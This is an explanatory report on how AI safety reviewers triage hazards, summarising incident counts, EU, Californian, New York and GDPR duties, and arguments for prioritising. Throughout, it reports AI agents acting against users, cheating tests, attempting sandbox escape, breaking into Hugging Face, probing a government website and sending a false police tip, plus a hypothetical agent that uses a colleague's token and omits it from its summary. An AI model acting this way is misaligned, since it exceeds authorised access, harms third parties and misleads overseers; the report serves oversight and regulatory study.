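# How AI safety audits and incident reviews decide what to examine

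## What happens to a hazard once it is reported to reviewers?

In an AI safety review, people examine an AI system, the company that develops it, or an event involving the system, and report what they found. Some reviewers work for the developer; others come from research organisations, audit firms or government bodies. They usually hear of more possible dangers than they have the time, staff or access to examine, so they look closely at some, briefly at others, and postpone or drop the rest.

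Here, a hazard is a feature or behaviour of an AI system that could lead to harm, whether or not it has yet. It becomes a raised hazard when someone reports it to the reviewers or an automated monitor flags it. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its developer or user had authorised. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident more narrowly, as an event involving actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" an AI hazard. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from these definitions. If an agent escapes its test environment but damages nothing, the event is an incident under the broader definition but only a hazard under the OECD's. Laws set their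 own thresholds for a "serious" incident.

In AI reviews, triage means sorting raised hazards by a rule that determines which ones reviewers examine, in what order and how deeply. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to French medical services, whose staff divided the wounded into immediate, urgent and non-urgent cases when there were too many to treat at once. Triage is distinct from scope, which is the systems, dates, questions and evidence that a review covers. A deferral is a recorded decision not to examine a raised hazard now, and the backlog is the set of raised hazards that still await a decision or an examination.

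### How many incidents there are

The counts current in 2026 run from a few dozen to tens of thousands, mostly because the people counting mean different things.

The smallest comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, with non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running programs or browsing the web. METR's online catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, attributes 18 of the incidents to METR's own tests, 24 to public documents, and 2 to companies that shared them anonymously.

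METR chose those 18 from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, keeping the most interesting ones after a "quick and ad-hoc review". It also acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents, or not disclosed them. The 44 are therefore a minimum, and they can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour.

Public databases cover a wider range of incidents. For one of them, the AI Incident Database, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD's own monitor counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Much of the difference between the two comes from their rules for inclusion. Both totals also include deliberate misuse and ordinary malfunctions, so they overlap only partly with METR's subject.

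The largest and least certain figure comes from Mills (2026), whose *Scoop* reported for the news site Axios on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of the results are not public, and Axios's sources knew of no tangible harm from the incidents, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Some of the cases come from tests in which the companies try to make their models misbehave. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* explains that the number is so high because a company can run its models hundreds of thousands of times, so even a small percentage of runs amounts to many events. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way.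 At that rate, 200,000 runs would yield 3,000 attempts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly attributed the delay in his company's disclosures to the "petabytes of agent activity logs" that its staff had to understand.

Even if most of these events are trivial, someone has to decide which ones are, and that person can't read every log with equal care.

### Four kinds of review

How a hazard reaches reviewers, and what they do with it, depends on the kind of review.

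In an audit, reviewers compare an AI system or its developer with stated claims or standards, such as a security rule or a company's assurance that its monitors catch misbehaving agents. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of the organisation's publications, includes a related exercise from October 2026. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. METR calls this red-teaming, and it is an audit only in the loose sense that outsiders tested a safeguard.

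A risk report is a developer's own written assessment of the dangers of its models, and outside reviewers mostly examine its argument. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also raised a hazard that the argument had not addressed, which was that AI might speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model.

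An incident review starts from an event, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. The reviewers try to establish what happened and sometimes why.

Handling individual flaw reports is more routine work, and it never ends. A user, a researcher or an automated monitor reports a problem, and staff decide whether it is real, how bad it is and who should deal with it. Software companies have done this for decades. Zhao and colleagues cite about 91 bug reports a day at Eclipse, a large open-source software project, and around 300 at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Auditors and incident reviewers can agree on a scope before they begin, but staff who handle flaw reports have little control over what arrives, so they are the most likely to build up a backlog.

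The same hazard can go through several kinds of review. A complaint to the flaw desk may lead to an incident review, and the developer may cite the result in its next risk report. Outsiders may then check that part of the report, and an auditor may later test whether the fix still works.

### One complaint, from intake to closure

The following case is hypothetical, but each step in it is ordinary. A software engineer asks an AI coding agent to fix a failing test. The test needs a database that the agent doesn't have permission to open. The agent searches the machine, finds a colleague's access token (a string of characters that works like a password) in an old settings file, logs in with it and makes the test pass. Its closing summary describes the fix but doesn't mention the token. Two days later the engineer notices the login and reports it to the agent's developer.

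When a report arrives, someone at the developer gives it a number and records the date, the sender and the product. The hazard can already drop out at this stage. The engineer who reported it may have written to a customer-support address where nobody recognises a safety matter, or forgotten to give the time of the login, so that staff cannot find the session. Sometimes it is unclear whose agent was involved. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes one such case. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9. It told the Canadian government on September 28, four months after the May attempt. Transluce could not confidently tie the attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had earlier attributed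 to that company's agents. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

Staff also merge messages at this stage. If three other customers have complained about borrowed tokens, a single entry for all four saves three investigations. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual difficulty that people report the same defect in different words, so the match goes unnoticed. For a safety review, it may be worse to merge reports that differ. If a clerk adds the engineer's message to an older complaint about tokens, reviewers can miss its one new detail, that the agent didn't say what it had done.

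The next step is screening, or triage proper. A screener rates the problem's severity, decides what type it is and assigns it to a team. Software developers use labels such as "blocker", "critical" and "minor". METR grades agent incidents on two scales: overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The borrowed token falls under overreach. It is harder to judge from one message whether the incomplete summary amounts to deception, and the screener's answer may determine how the complaint is handled. A screener who sees only an untidy settings file will call it minor and defer it, while one who suspects concealment will escalate it to senior staff the same day.

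A complaint can also get stuck between teams. Security staff may see it as a question of model behaviour, while the model-behaviour team thinks the customer should have secured the token. Software engineers call this "bug tossing", and it delays repairs. The delay can look like a deferral even though nobody has made a decision. A real deferral leaves a written reason and, ideally, a date for another review.

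If the complaint survives screening, investigators try to explain what happened. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors are choices in training and design. For example, the developer may have rewarded the model for passing tests by any means. Contextual factors are features of the setting, in this case a live token in a file the agent could read. Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's own handling of the task, such as treating a refusal of access as a technical fault to work around. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's actions, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools. If the customer deletes its logs after a month and the complaint waited for six weeks, the inquiry may end here for lack of evidence, even though no one decided to drop it.

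A thorough inquiry requires much more. According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July 2026 that investigators establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, tracing it to particular training runs if possible. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to get the basic facts out. For the token, investigators might need only an afternoon to confirm the login and search for others like it. If they find forty, they will probably merge them into one inquiry about a pattern and escalate that.

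The reviewers then write a finding, and their confidence may vary from point to point. They might be sure that the agent used the token, fairly confident that it had read the refusal of access, and unable to say whether training encouraged the behaviour. Companies tend to publish little about causes. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger by Manifold Security, an AI security company, of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of them and the exact model and version in 12%, and the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. These figures measure only what companies published, and some may well have known the cause and withheld it.

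The last step is closure. Staff can close an entry because they have fixed the problem, a manager has accepted the risk, there is no more evidence to examine, or the entry was a duplicate. A closed entry does not always mean that the hazard has gone. In the invented case, the customer cancels the token and the engineer is content, but the agent is still as likely to borrow the next one it finds. In a real case, on July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic disclosed this on October 9 and said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. The tip did no known damage and needed no further action, but only later tests can show whether the change in training works, and a careful reviewer would keep an entry open for that.

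### Four duties

People who ask whether reviewers "addressed" a hazard may mean any of four things. This report uses its own working division of these meanings, given below, which does not come from a law or standard.

Recording a hazard means making an entry that someone else can find and understand later. Answering means telling the person who raised the hazard what became of it, even if nobody will look at it this year. Investigating means gathering evidence about what happened, how serious it is and what caused it. Resolving means removing the hazard, or reducing it to a level that an authorized person accepts.

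A reported hazard can lead to a fix, an investigation or a reply to whoever reported it, and each can happen without the others. The developer could resolve much of the token problem by stopping its agents from reading settings files at all, without ever investigating the engineer's case. Investigators could trace the behaviour to a training run and have no remedy to offer. If an automated monitor made the report, there is nobody to reply to, except perhaps the team that runs it.

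The steps also differ in how much time and effort they take. A record takes minutes and an answer perhaps an hour, while an investigation can occupy several people for months, and nobody can promise in advance that a resolution exists. A reviewer can therefore be required to record and answer every hazard raised, but to investigate and resolve only some. METR's proposal divides the work in roughly this way. Companies would log incidents systematically, and the most serious would get deeper inquiries. The proposal is less explicit about answering the people who raise hazards, and for an outsider like the engineer, an answer may be the only sign that anyone read the message.

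A completeness duty is an obligation to do any one of these four things for every hazard of a stated kind. Recording every such hazard takes only decent bookkeeping, but investigating every one could take up all of a review team's time.

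## Does any law or standard require every hazard to be addressed?

None of the main AI laws requires anyone to investigate and resolve every hazard that somebody raises. Lawmakers have mostly limited the most demanding duties to a few kinds of event, with lighter duties covering a wider range. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system that kills someone must report the death, investigate it and take corrective action. A regulator who receives an ordinary complaint about the same system need only take it into account. The Act's risk-management rule comes closest to a universal duty. It covers each foreseeable hazard of certain systems, but it has exceptions and doesn't apply yet.

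A duty to report an incident to a regulator counts here as a duty to record it, because the report creates an entry outside the company that other people can find later.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. Its main incident duty, in Article 73, falls on the provider, which is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The duty covers only high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates. Others are used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment, education, border control and the administration of justice.

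The definition of a serious incident is in the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of the Commission's online edition of the Act. An incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
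- serious harm to property or the environment

Actual harm is therefore necessary, as under the OECD's definition, so an agent's harmless escape from a test environment does not count. A breach of fundamental rights is the outcome with the least clear limits, because those rights include privacy and non-discrimination, and a breach of either can be slight. In the hypothetical case of the coding agent that borrowed a colleague's access token, a lawyer could argue that the login broke data-protection law if the database held personal data. But a general coding agent is probably not a high-risk system, in which case Article 73 would not apply to it.

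The European Commission's *Article 73*, as amended to July 27, 2026, sets out the reporting procedure. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products, in the country where the incident occurred. It must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that can't establish the facts in time may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

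After reporting, the provider must carry out the "necessary investigations" without delay, including a risk assessment and corrective action. If an investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. A provider therefore owes three of the four duties for each serious incident, even if it has too many incidents to handle. Article 73 does not specify how thorough each investigation must be. A provider might spend an afternoon on one incident and six months on another, and a reviewer who thought the first investigation inadequate would have to argue about what was "necessary".

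Regulators have a shorter deadline and a vaguer task. Within seven days of receiving the report, the authority must take "appropriate measures" under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020. These measures mainly concern products that present a serious risk, which authorities must withdraw or recall if nothing else will remove that risk. METR estimates that a full investigation takes much longer than seven days, so the rule can hardly require a regulator to find the root cause. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident "whether or not they have taken action on it", so the drafters evidently expected that authorities would sometimes take no action.

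The first aim of incident reporting in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that lets authorities identify potentially harmful patterns. Regulators can see a pattern only if the records are reasonably complete, which is a good reason to require a report of every serious incident even if nobody has time to study each one.

There are exceptions for products that other rules already cover. Under Article 73, for example, providers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because they report injuries under medical-device law.

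The 15 days start only when the provider or user becomes aware of the incident, so they may never start if a screener has filed the complaint as minor. Article 72 of the Act reduces this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale under a written plan. But each provider writes its own plan, and the Commission's guidance on how to write one is not due until September 2027.

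### When the incident duty starts

The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive purposes, and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products and their safety components.

It is less clear whether the Omnibus also postponed incident reporting. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the rest of the Act, except for the postponed provisions, began to apply on August 2, 2026. On a literal reading, providers must therefore already report incidents. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes the opposite view in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which give the two later dates for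 incident reporting as well.

The bank's reading is probably more workable, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed. Until they apply, it is hard to say who the providers of high-risk systems are. But the amended Act doesn't state this reading outright, and a provider whose system seriously injured someone before December 2027 would be taking a legal risk if it didn't report the injury.

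Some systems may never come under the duty to report serious incidents. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without taking on the new obligations. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030. An auditor checking whether a company reported all its serious incidents first has to find out which of its products the duty covers.

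### Complaints and expert warnings

Most people who notice a hazard are neither providers nor regulators, but Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. Authorities must take complaints "into account" in their surveillance work and handle them under their own procedures, according to *Article 85*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision.

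Regulation 2019/1020 requires authorities to have a procedure for following up complaints and to choose which products to check according to risk, with consumer complaints as one of the factors. A complaint can therefore raise a product's priority, but it doesn't oblige the regulator to open a case. Article 85 also sets no deadline for a reply. National administrative law may give the complainant more rights.

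For some systems, the regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Omnibus made it solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a model developer's own chatbot. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The office also supervises AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. It "may" investigate when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it "may" use its powers after a complaint.

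A national regulator with good reason to suspect a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request that sets out the facts and the provisions at issue. The AI Office must reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it won't. It doesn't have to investigate, but the duty to reply has some force, because an office that must write down its reasons for refusing can't ignore the request. A member of the public who complains about the same conduct has no equivalent right under the Omnibus, and may do better to persuade a national regulator to make the request.

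The AI Office has less freedom once it has opened a case. If it finds a breach, it must adopt a decision establishing the breach and, where relevant, order the company to comply within a reasonable period. If it finds no grounds for such a decision, it must formally close the case. It can also end the case by accepting binding promises from the company, but may reopen it if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the company's information turns out to have been misleading. The time limit is five years from the breach, or from the end of a continuing breach, so a regulator that keeps deferring a matter may lose the power to act on it.

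Expert warnings about general-purpose models follow a separate process, but the Commission still has discretion over whether to assess them. Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts may alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). It must also set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter, after informing a board of member-state representatives.

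### Hazards that developers must look for

The duties described so far arise from an event, a complaint or a warning. Other rules require developers to search for hazards before anyone raises them, and of these, EU law comes closest to covering every hazard.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and analyse its known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must then take measures that reduce the remaining risk "associated with each hazard" to an acceptable level. These requirements have been postponed and will apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

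The phrase "each hazard" makes Article 9 a duty to resolve hazards, but the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider also makes the first judgment about what is acceptable. A hazard can lawfully stay in the product if the provider has examined it and can defend leaving it there. An auditor can check that the analysis exists and challenge its reasoning, but Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

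Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks specific to such models' capabilities that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market. They must also track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers these duties in its Safety and Security chapter, and most of these developers use it for practical detail. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

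Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* lists four risks that developers who sign the code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyber attacks; and the manipulation of human behaviour and opinion. Developers cannot defer any of these just because nobody has complained about it.

A developer that signs the code must also look for further risks itself. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the process that the developer follows for each major decision, such as releasing a new model or starting a large training run. The developer lists potential risks from broad types that the code supplies, including risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society's well-being, and then determines which of them are systemic for its model. Early drafts of the code included breaches of fundamental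 rights among the risks that developers must always assess. The final version includes them only among the broad types, so a developer has to consider them but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

An outside reviewer can fairly easily check whether a developer assessed the four compulsory risks. But whether the developer should have added a fifth is open to argument, as with the hazard that METR found missing from Anthropic's risk report.

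The code also sets its own deadlines for reporting incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for deaths, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Updates are due every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

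The code also sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the developer's control. The Act's definition of a serious incident has no such category. An escape could therefore be reportable under the code before it has injured anyone, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks like the kind of event the five-day rule is meant to cover.

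Signatories must monitor news coverage, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and give users and outsiders a clear way to report them. Their own reports to the authorities must cover corrective actions and include a root cause analysis, so in practice they must also investigate the incidents they report. The main uncertainty is which incidents qualify. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* names the criteria for reporting serious incidents as one of the questions the code leaves unanswered, and that gap gives developers some leeway.

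### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with a very large amount of computation. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

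The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
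- deception by a model against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception of this kind is reportable even if it has harmed nobody, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Much of what is known about deceptive models comes from such tests. The borrowed token would not qualify either. The agent gave its user an incomplete summary, but it didn't try to defeat its developer's monitoring, and logging in to a database is far from catastrophic.

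SB 53 also sets a triage rule. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers. It must also give the public a way to report incidents, but it only "may" review those reports. This sensibly protects a small staff from too many messages, but it also means the office doesn't have to review the reports most likely to reveal an incident that a developer missed or kept quiet.

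The law requires large frontier developers to update certain employees who report concerns, but not an engineer at a customer company who reports a borrowed token. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must give staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to raise concerns. These staff must believe in good faith that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's frontier-AI provisions. The company must then send the person a monthly update on its investigation and its response. It must also share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, with an exception where the concern is about one of them.

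SB 53's monthly updates on an investigation imply that there is one, but the law doesn't specify how thorough it must be. An employee could receive months of accurate updates about a minimal investigation, though a company would find it hard to defend a year of updates reporting no progress. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The company largely chooses what that response involves. An auditor could hold the company to its published promises, but SB 53 would give little help in judging whether it had promised enough.

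New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. After three days a developer may know what its system did but not why, so early reports will probably contain less about causes. As in California, developers must tell the state about the incident but can mostly decide how far to investigate it.

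Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. Unlike incident reports, which are triggered by specific events, these audits follow a schedule and look back over the year. The auditor can check whether the company reported what it should have, including events it had classed as minor. However, an annual audit does not necessarily examine every hazard raised that year. Unless a rule fixes the sample, the auditor has to decide how many entries in the company's log to open and how thoroughly to investigate each one, much as auditors of large online platforms do under the EU's Digital Services Act.

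### A duty to handle every complaint

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes a much broader duty. It requires each national data-protection authority to handle every complaint from a person whose data is at issue. The authority must investigate the complaint "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant about progress and the outcome within a reasonable period. A complainant who is not told about either within three months can go to court. These rules cover AI systems that process personal data, as many do.

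So the complainant is entitled to have the complaint handled, investigated to some depth and answered. Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice address what is left to the authority's discretion.

The first, C-768/21, came in September 2024. An employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The bank did not tell the customer, who found out and complained. Hesse's data-protection authority decided not to act against the bank, so the customer asked a court to make the authority act, in particular by fining the bank.

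The Court held that an authority that has established a breach does not have to use its corrective powers if doing so is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate to remedy the problem and fully enforce the regulation. It might exceptionally refrain if the organisation had acted as soon as it learned of the breach to end it and prevent a repetition. A complainant has no right to insist on a fine. However, the authority must look into the complaint with due care before deciding that no remedy is needed.

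The second case, C-416/23, was decided in January 2025. The Austrian authority had refused to act on a man's complaint because he had sent it 77 similar ones in about 20 months, against various organisations. The GDPR allows an authority to refuse "excessive" requests or charge a reasonable fee for them. The Court agreed that this exception covers complaints, but held that a large number does not by itself make them excessive. The authority must show that the person had an abusive intention, for instance that the complaints did not really serve to protect his rights. It may then charge a fee or refuse to act, if it gives reasons and its choice is proportionate.

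The Court also noted that member states must give their authorities enough resources to deal with complaints. This may be the most consequential part of the ruling for anyone designing an AI complaints system. A regulator that must address every complaint can't manage its workload by turning away the most persistent complainants, so if complaints increase, the government has to pay for more staff or accept slower work.

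Under the AI Act, the AI Office can choose whether to open a case after a complaint, but must adopt a decision if it finds a breach. Under the GDPR, a data-protection authority must take up the complaint, but has more discretion than the AI Office to decide that a breach needs no remedy. The GDPR is clearly better for someone who wants to be heard. The AI Act's approach is easier on a regulator that expects far more complaints than it can investigate.

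### Which duties are common

The texts largely support the view that duties to record and report are common, while duties to investigate or resolve everything are rare. Serious incidents are an exception. Article 73 and the EU code require the developer to investigate each one, and Article 73 also requires corrective action each time. Lawmakers have been willing to require thorough work on every serious incident as long as the definition of "serious" keeps the number of cases small.

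Answering a report takes little effort, but these rules rarely require it. Under them, only employees in California, people who complain under the GDPR and national regulators who write to the AI Office can insist on a reply. An ordinary user who reports a dangerous AI system to its developer has no right to a reply under any of the AI-specific rules. Organisations are also free to set their own priorities under voluntary guidance such as the risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

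In the table, "none" means that the provisions discussed here impose no such duty, though other laws may. The table omits Illinois's SB 315 because its annual audit is not tied to particular hazards.

| Rule, and who must act | Record or report | Answer the person who raised it | Investigate | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73: providers of high-risk systems | Every serious incident, within 2, 10 or 15 days | None | Every serious incident, without delay; depth open | Corrective action; no fixed deadline |
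| AI Act, Article 73: national regulators | Notify the Commission of every serious incident | None | Depth open | "Appropriate measures" within 7 days |
| AI Act, Article 85: national regulators | Take complaints into account | None | Discretionary | Discretionary |
| AI Act, Article 75: AI Office, on requests from national regulators | None | Within 4 months, with reasons for any refusal | Discretionary | Decision required if it finds a breach |
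| AI Act, Article 90: Commission, on alerts from the scientific panel | None | None | Discretionary | Discretionary |
| AI Act, Article 9: providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks | None | The same risks | To an acceptable level, where reasonably possible |
| EU code of practice: developers that signed | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | None | Four named risks, others the developer identifies, and the root cause of serious incidents | Reduce systemic risks; report corrective actions |
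| California SB 53: frontier developers, on incidents | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | None | Large developers follow their own published framework | Large developers follow their own published framework |
| California SB 53: large frontier developers, on staff concerns | Anonymous channel; quarterly reports to directors | Monthly updates | Implied; depth open | None |
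| New York RAISE Act: frontier developers, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | None | Mostly left to the developer | Mostly left to the developer |
| GDPR: data-protection authorities | Every complaint, unless unfounded or abusive | Progress and outcome; court action possible after 3 months' silence | Every complaint, "to the extent appropriate" | Discretionary if a remedy is unnecessary or disproportionate |

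## Is it defensible to leave some hazards unexamined?

For anything less than a serious incident, the law mostly lets reviewers choose which hazards to investigate. Whether they can justify leaving some out is a separate question. Recording every hazard takes so little effort that it needs little defence. People disagree about hazards that are logged without anyone gathering evidence about them.

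### The case for putting grave hazards first

The argument for prioritising is short:

1. A review team has a limited number of hours, and more hazards than it can investigate in that time.
2. Some hazards could do far more harm than others.
3. An hour that the team spends on a minor hazard is an hour it can't spend on a grave one.
4. The team will therefore prevent more harm if it investigates the gravest hazards first and leaves the least serious alone when its hours run out.

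Suppose a team has 400 hours in a month and receives 100 reports. Two describe grave hazards that would each take 150 hours to investigate properly. If the team divides its time equally, every report gets four hours, which is too little to investigate either grave hazard properly. If it investigates those two first, it has 100 hours left for the other 98 reports, or about an hour each.

*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, supports this reasoning. It warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because nobody can eliminate all incidents, and that unrealistic expectations may waste scarce resources and make triage impractical. It calls for the highest risks to get the most urgent and thorough treatment but doesn't specify how much risk is tolerable, so two companies could apply its advice to the same list of hazards and stop at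 different points. However, where severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, it says development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk, so a developer can't simply rank such a hazard below others and continue.

NIST's advice on what to rank low is more doubtful. It suggests that systems may need less attention at first if they interact only with other computers and their training data is not sensitive. Today's AI agents probably wouldn't meet the training data condition, but the break-in at Hugging Face shows that a system can cause a serious incident without interacting with people. NIST does ask for regular reassessment, for a similar reason, and is now revising the framework.

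The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights add a second test of whether the response to a harm can wait. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles unanimously in 2011 (Shift, *About This Interactive Version*). Under Principle 24, a company that must prioritise should start with the most severe impacts, or those "where delayed response would make them irremediable" (Global NAPs, *Guiding Principle 24*). In the official commentary, severity depends on scale, scope and irremediable character, which roughly mean how bad the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be put right (Shift, *PILLAR 2*).

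The two tests can rank cases differently. A reviewer who ranked only by severity would examine a graver case before the engineer's complaint about a borrowed access token. But if the customer deletes its logs after a month, and the records in the graver case will last a year, the reviewer should probably spend an hour copying the logs first. Principle 24 is about harm to people, but the same reasoning applies to lost evidence.

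Principle 24 gives little support to skipping hazards. Under its commentary, companies should address all their harmful impacts, though they may be unable to address them all at the same time. A company can put a minor harm last, but if new cases keep pushing that harm back down the list, the company has in practice dropped it, which the principle doesn't justify.

The best reply to the argument for prioritising is that somebody chose how many hours the team would have. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar point about the resources of data-protection authorities. A developer that runs its models hundreds of thousands of times can presumably pay more people to read the results. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a company that says its team had too little time, but it doesn't remove the need to choose. A team twice the size would still do more good by starting with the most serious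 hazards, if it could identify them.

### The case for examining everything

That proviso is the basis of the most serious objection to triage:

1. Triage ranks hazards by severity before anyone has investigated them.
2. People often learn how severe a hazard is only by investigating it.
3. Triage will therefore put some grave hazards among the minor ones, and because nobody investigates those, nobody will discover the mistake.

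NIST's own chapter supports the second premise. Some AI risks are latent at first and grow as the system changes, so an early measurement may differ from a later one. NIST adds that an organisation that can't measure a risk shouldn't conclude that the risk is either high or low. A screener who marks a poorly understood hazard "minor" makes this mistake.

A defender of triage can reply that a ranking doesn't have to be right every time to do better than dividing attention equally. A brief look also takes little time and corrects some of the ranking's errors, and reviewers can investigate a few "minor" hazards at random to learn how often they misjudge them. This seems right for most hazards, but it works less well when a brief look reveals nothing, for example because an agent left the important step out of its summary.

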